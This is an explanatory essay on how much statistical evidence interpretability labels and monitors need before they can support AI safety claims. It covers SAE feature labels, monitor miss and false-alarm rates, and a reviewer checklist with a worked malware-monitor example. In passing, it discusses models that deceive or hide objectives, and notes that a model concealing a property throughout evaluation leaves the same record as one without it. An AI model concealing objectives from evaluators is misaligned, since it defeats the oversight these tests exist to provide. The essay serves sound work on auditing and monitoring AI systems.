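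A claim about what caused a behaviour should rest on the stronger evidence in the mechanism row. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't assign a semantic role to a component without matched intervention tests, even if they find that the component matters to the output, can read a variable from it, and can reverse the damage from ablating it.

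For a claim of absence, the developer has to show that the test would have found the property if the model had it.

### Labels that pass by luck

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of which represents deception, and each is checked for the label "deception" with a test that wrongly passes 5 percent of false labels. About 819 features will pass by chance. If 200 features do represent deception and the test catches 80 percent of them, 160 correct labels will pass along with about 809 wrong ones, so more than four in five of the passing features will be mislabelled.

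The researcher therefore has to choose the feature, the wording of its label, the firing threshold and the pass mark before testing on new data. One false label chosen from the 819 has only a 5 percent chance of passing again, but if all 819 were retested, about 41 would still pass. Guo and colleagues chose features on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 others.

Researchers who test many features at once can use a stricter significance threshold. The simplest correction divides 5 percent by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, this means accepting only results that chance would produce about three times in a million. This keeps out false labels but also rejects many true ones.

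Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a gentler method called knockoffs. For each feature, a program makes a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds nothing to a prediction of the target. A classifier then trains on the real and fake features together, and each real feature gets the score

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is its weight and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of its copy. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of features that lose by some margin is an estimate of how many useless ones win by that margin. The method looks for the smallest margin $t$ at which

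$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

and keeps the features that win by at least that much. Applied to the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia-70M, with the sentiment of film reviews as the target, it kept 129. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 10 percent of the features it keeps will be false on average, or 13 of the 129.

The other 75 percent of features may still carry signal about sentiment, contrary to Enkhbayar's conclusion, because a feature can fail the test if the sample is too small or if a near-duplicate received the weight in the classifier. The method also models activations with a bell curve, which is a poor fit for features that are usually at exactly zero. Finally, the label "relevant to sentiment" doesn't specify what a feature represents or whether the model uses it.

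Near-duplicates are the main concern of *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026). Its method, CUTTIE, groups units with similar activations into a tree. It tests the whole layer first and moves down to a smaller group only if the larger one passes. At each step, it asks whether the group carries information about the target that the rest of the layer lacks. A group of $|C|$ units in a layer of $M$ passes if

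$$p_C \le 0.05 \times \frac{|C|}{M}$$

so small groups face a stricter test than large ones. Two units with the same information may both fail alone, because neither adds anything to the other, yet pass as a pair. If each test is valid, the chance of even one false finding in the tree is at most 5 percent. The researchers trained the model on one sample, built the tree on another and ran the tests on a third.

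The researchers applied CUTTIE to a network that predicts DNA activity in the cells of zebrafish embryos, and CUTTIE hasn't had a comparable test on language models. The 5 percent guarantee also covers only the finding that a group carries information about the target. The researchers name the DNA pattern in a separate step afterwards, and that name can be wrong.

### What happens to labels that pass

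*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how often labels that pass an association test also pass an intervention test. The researchers trained four SAEs on two Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next token most over-represented where the feature fired. A label passed the association test if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. All sixteen deliberately meaningless features, such as random directions, failed this test.

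They then ablated the 150 features with the strongest association from each SAE, using text not used for training or labelling. They counted a label as supported if the ablation hurt predictions of the label's token significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 features they could test, 45 percent passed. Control features that had other labels but fired about as often and as strongly passed for the same tokens 0.5 percent of the time.

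The association was therefore informative, but more than half of the labels didn't predict the effect of ablation. Some of these failures may be due to the ablation test itself. The researchers checked the test with directions built to affect the chosen token. In the smaller model, it detected 90 percent of these directions, and 40 percent of the feature labels passed. In the larger model, many of the built directions had the wrong effect, so failing the test there is only weak evidence against a label. When the researchers instead activated features where they were normally inactive, 65 percent of labels passed, and 70 percent passed at least one of the two tests.

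A reviewer should ask for both kinds of control: meaningless features that ought to fail, and known effects that the test ought to find.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a developer says that a monitor misses fewer than 5 percent of dangerous cases. If the true miss rate were 5 percent, the chance of detecting $n$ independent cases in a row would be $0.95^n$. This first drops below 5 percent at 59 cases:

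$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

A monitor that detects 59 out of 59 cases supports the claim that its miss rate is under 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A test that allows one miss needs 93 cases. To support a miss rate under 1 percent at the same confidence, the monitor has to detect 299 out of 299.

The cases have to be independent, because fifty-nine rewordings of one scenario mostly test whether the monitor recognises that scenario. *The Agent Knew* (2026), which uses internal states to forecast unauthorised actions by AI agents, accounts for this by resampling whole scenarios to calculate its margins of error. The researchers also locked each confirmatory test before its data existed and kept failed tests in the record. They measured the chance level by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, and it averaged 0.46 rather than the 0.5 most people would have assumed.

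Choosing a description from a long list raises the number of cases again. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a measured score can be from the true one when a program picks the best of $K$ candidate concepts. Take the share of inputs containing the concept that also fire the neuron. Their bound implies that measuring this share with an error of at most $r$, with confidence $1-\delta$, needs

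$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2r^2}$$

inputs that contain the concept. (Yan and colleagues call this share recall, because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept.) With one concept chosen in advance, an error of at most 0.05 at 95 percent confidence takes 738 such inputs. With all 1,197 of Broden's classes as candidates, it takes about 2,155. If the concept appears in one input in 1,000, even the lower figure means going through 738,000 random inputs. The bound is a worst case, so fewer will often do.

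Yan and colleagues also suggest a test of stability that takes little compute. A program resamples the dataset 100 times, labels the neuron each time, and reports the smallest set of concepts that accounts for at least 95 runs. A neuron whose set contains six unrelated concepts shouldn't have a one-word label. The test can't help if the right concept isn't among the candidates.

A monitor for rare behaviour also needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose it catches 90 percent of real cases, raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest, and looks for something that happens once in 1,000 transcripts. In 100,000 transcripts there are 100 real cases, of which it catches 90. It also raises 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

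$$\frac{90}{90+999} \approx 0.083$$

or about 8 percent. Better detection barely helps. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses with 1 percent false alarms, and at this rate of deception about 9 percent of their alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor that catches 90 percent would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 percent. Showing that its rate is that low takes roughly 3,300 harmless transcripts without a single false alarm.

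An 8 percent success rate may be acceptable if a person can check each alarm in a minute, but it is far too low for a system that suspends users automatically.

### Why a silent feature does not show absence

A feature labelled "hidden objective" can stay inactive even if the model has a hidden objective. The SAE may have no working feature for the concept because its training text contained too few examples. The information may be spread over several features, or a more specific feature may fire in place of the general one. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that for these reasons an inactive feature isn't evidence that the information is absent. Some of the information may also be in the reconstruction error, which no feature covers.

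Behavioural testing has a similar limitation. Seth and Sankarapu note that a model that hides a property throughout its evaluation produces the same record as a model that never had it. They argue that behavioural tests can't verify the absence of hidden objectives or deception, and that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to do so alone.

A clean result is worth only as much as the test's chance of finding the property. Suppose reviewers think there's a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and their audit would find one 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

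$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 0.02$$

or 2 percent. But the figure of 80 percent probably comes from objectives that researchers planted. If the audit finds only 30 percent of those that arise naturally, the chance falls just to 7 percent. Nobody knows which figure to use, since researchers have so few confirmed natural examples to test on.

A developer can make the narrower claim that the behaviour is rare under the conditions tested. If a monitor is known to catch at least a share $s$ of cases, and reviewers confirm none of its alarms in $n$ independent transcripts, then with 95 percent confidence the behaviour occurs in fewer than about $3/(ns)$ of transcripts from those conditions. For 10,000 transcripts and a monitor that catches 90 percent of cases, the limit is about 1 in 3,000. This provides very little evidence about whether a rare trigger would cause the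 behaviour.

### What safety cases, laws and standards ask for

Developers increasingly present such arguments as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists interpretability as one kind of evidence, suited to explaining why behaviour is safe or unsafe. Its criteria are that evidence should be independent, recent, reproducible, representative and broad in coverage. The criteria are sensible but set no thresholds for passing. For a concept label, "recent" would mean that the test used the version of the model being offered, and "independent" would mean that someone other than the label's author ran the test.

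Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask people making a safety case to identify its simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. This is a good test for concept labels, since nearly every short label is a simplification. The label "deception" may be true enough for sorting transcripts but too loose to support a claim that the model doesn't deceive. They have tried the method on a fictional robotics company and a published argument about AI risk, but not yet on a real release decision.

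Industries with older safety rules don't supply a ready-made standard either. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi et al., 2026) examined four publications on the safety of machine learning in automated driving and found that such standards state the required outcomes without prescribing methods. Where a standard asks for an analysis of causes and effects, Priyadershi et al. take it to require evidence from interventions, though they acknowledge that this reading is their own choice.

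Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments on AI. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but the article doesn't define how accurate an interpretation must be or how to check it. California's SB-53 relies on disclosure and incident reports. An earlier bill, which failed, would have required outside safety assessments. Of the seven instruments Seth and Sankarapu examined most closely, three accept only behavioural tests as evidence, and the other four also accept documentation.

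On this evidence, no law, company framework or official guideline specifies how accurate a concept label must be to support a safety claim. But Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. They could also have missed a requirement in one company's policy, because companies' voluntary frameworks share a single entry.

They propose a pilot that would set numbers. A developer would make a claim that an outside verifier can test, such as that the model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons. It would support the claim in three ways:

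- a probe that recognises the relevant prompts, with an AUC of at least 0.95 on new cases;
- an ablation that reduces refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations;
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent body would set these minimums in advance, and the verifier would publish the result whatever it was.

Fixing the numbers beforehand and publishing failures would both be improvements. But a probe with an AUC of 0.95 can still be useless as a monitor. If every dangerous prompt scores higher than 95 percent of harmless ones but lower than the remaining 5 percent, the AUC is 0.95, but the probe catches none of the dangerous prompts at a threshold that allows 1 percent false alarms. The pilot is also limited to claims that the verifier can decide on test cases, which excludes "this model has no hidden objectives", the kind of claim that motivates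 the proposal. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a probe can pass without being the right account of the mechanism. They say that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, similarly says that findings about a model's internals can suggest new tests of its safeguards but can't certify the model as safe.

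### Objections to strict tests

Strict tests require many cases. Checking every label in a catalogue of 16,384 features on 59 cases each would take nearly a million, most of them for features that nobody will ever use. Strict tests also reject promising labels. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, requiring support from ablation would have rejected a quarter of the features tested, even though they passed the other intervention.

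Both points are right about exploration, and nobody needs to verify a whole catalogue. But a safety case usually depends on only a handful of labels, and checking 59 cases for each takes few resources compared with training the model. A label that fails one test can still be kept as a lead.

A better objection is that a monitor doesn't need an accurate label. If it catches 95 percent of malware requests, it doesn't matter to the people who respond to its alerts whether the unit it reads represents malware, politeness or no concept we can name.

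This holds as long as conditions stay the same. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in a model that reads chest X-rays. The neuron is labeled "lung opacity", a sign of pneumonia, but it responds to a marking that one hospital prints on its scans. If that hospital sends its sickest patients to a machine that prints the marking, the neuron will predict pneumonia well there. At another hospital it may predict nothing, and a doctor who believes the label has no reason to expect the failure.

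People use a monitor's label to guess where it will keep working, so a wrong label can make them trust the monitor under changes that may stop it working. A team that can't show the label is correct can drop it and call the monitor something like "unit 812, tested at hospital A in May", so that anyone who moves it elsewhere can see that it needs a new test.

### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Claim.** What exactly does the developer say, about which version of the model and in which conditions? Is it a lead, a monitor, a cause or an absence?
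2. **Origin.** Who or what wrote the label, and from which examples? Who decided which test cases contain the concept, and by what definition?
3. **Selection.** How many features, wordings and thresholds did the team try? Did it fix all of them before collecting the test data?
4. **Errors.** What are the precision and recall on new text, including near misses and weak activations? How many of the cases are independent?
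5. **Baselines.** Does the label beat shuffled descriptions, a keyword search and a supervised probe? If the claim is that the model learned the concept, does it beat a randomised model?
6. **Neighbours.** If the claim is about this feature in particular, do similar features fail the same test?
7. **Cause.** If the claim is causal, did an intervention within the natural range have the effect predicted in advance, with controls and evidence of the usual pathway?
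8. **Absence.** If the claim is that something is missing, how often does the test find it when it's there?
9. **Expiry.** Which changes to the model, the SAE or the users would require a new test?

Items 1 to 4 apply to any label that supports a safety claim. The others depend on what the developer says.

### The checklist applied to one label

A developer's safety case might include the sentence "Internal monitoring shows that people are not using the model to write malware." The monitor in this example is one of 16,384 SAE features. A language model described it as "requests for malicious code", and it has a detection score of 0.93.

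The reviewer first splits the sentence into a claim about a monitor (the feature catches malware requests) and a claim of absence (there were no such requests to catch). Neither claim concerns causes or compares the feature with its neighbours, so items 6 and 7 don't apply.

The feature's description is based on the 20 examples that activated it most strongly. The developer chose the feature because, of all 16,384, it best separated 200 malware requests from 200 random conversations. One employee had sorted these into the two groups without a written definition. The reviewer treats the result as a reason to investigate further. The developer then commits to the feature and its threshold, and two security specialists write a definition that settles questions such as whether a student's keylogger for a class counts. The specialists label new conversations without seeing the activations.

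The new set includes 59 malware requests from 59 different users, and the feature fires on 58 of them. With one miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 7.8 percent, so the developer can't claim a rate under 5 percent. Adding cases until the figure improved would give the label extra chances to pass. The developer must therefore either plan a fresh test of 93 requests or accept the weaker claim of "under 8 percent", and it chooses the weaker claim.

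The false-alarm rate is 1 percent on ordinary conversations, but the feature fires on 120 of 300 near misses, such as news stories about viruses and questions about antivirus software. It evidently responds to malware as a topic, so the developer changes the label to "discussion of malware". The monitor is still useful because people check its alarms. A keyword search catches only 31 of the 59 requests, and a supervised probe does about as well as the feature, so there's no strong reason to replace the feature with either.

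For the claim of absence, the developer runs the monitor on 20,000 randomly chosen conversations from one month. It raises 210 alarms, and the specialists confirm none of them as a malware request. Since the monitor catches at least 92 percent of requests like those in the test, the true rate is below

$$\frac{3}{20{,}000 \times 0.92} \approx 0.00016$$

or about 1 in 6,000. The calculation combines two limits that each have 95 percent confidence, so the result has at least 90 percent.

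The reviewer rewrites the original sentence to say that in that month, fewer than about 1 in 6,000 conversations contained a malware request of the kinds tested, and that this figure applies only until the developer updates the model or the SAE. The figure doesn't cover users who wrote in other languages or split a request over several conversations, because the 59 test cases included neither.
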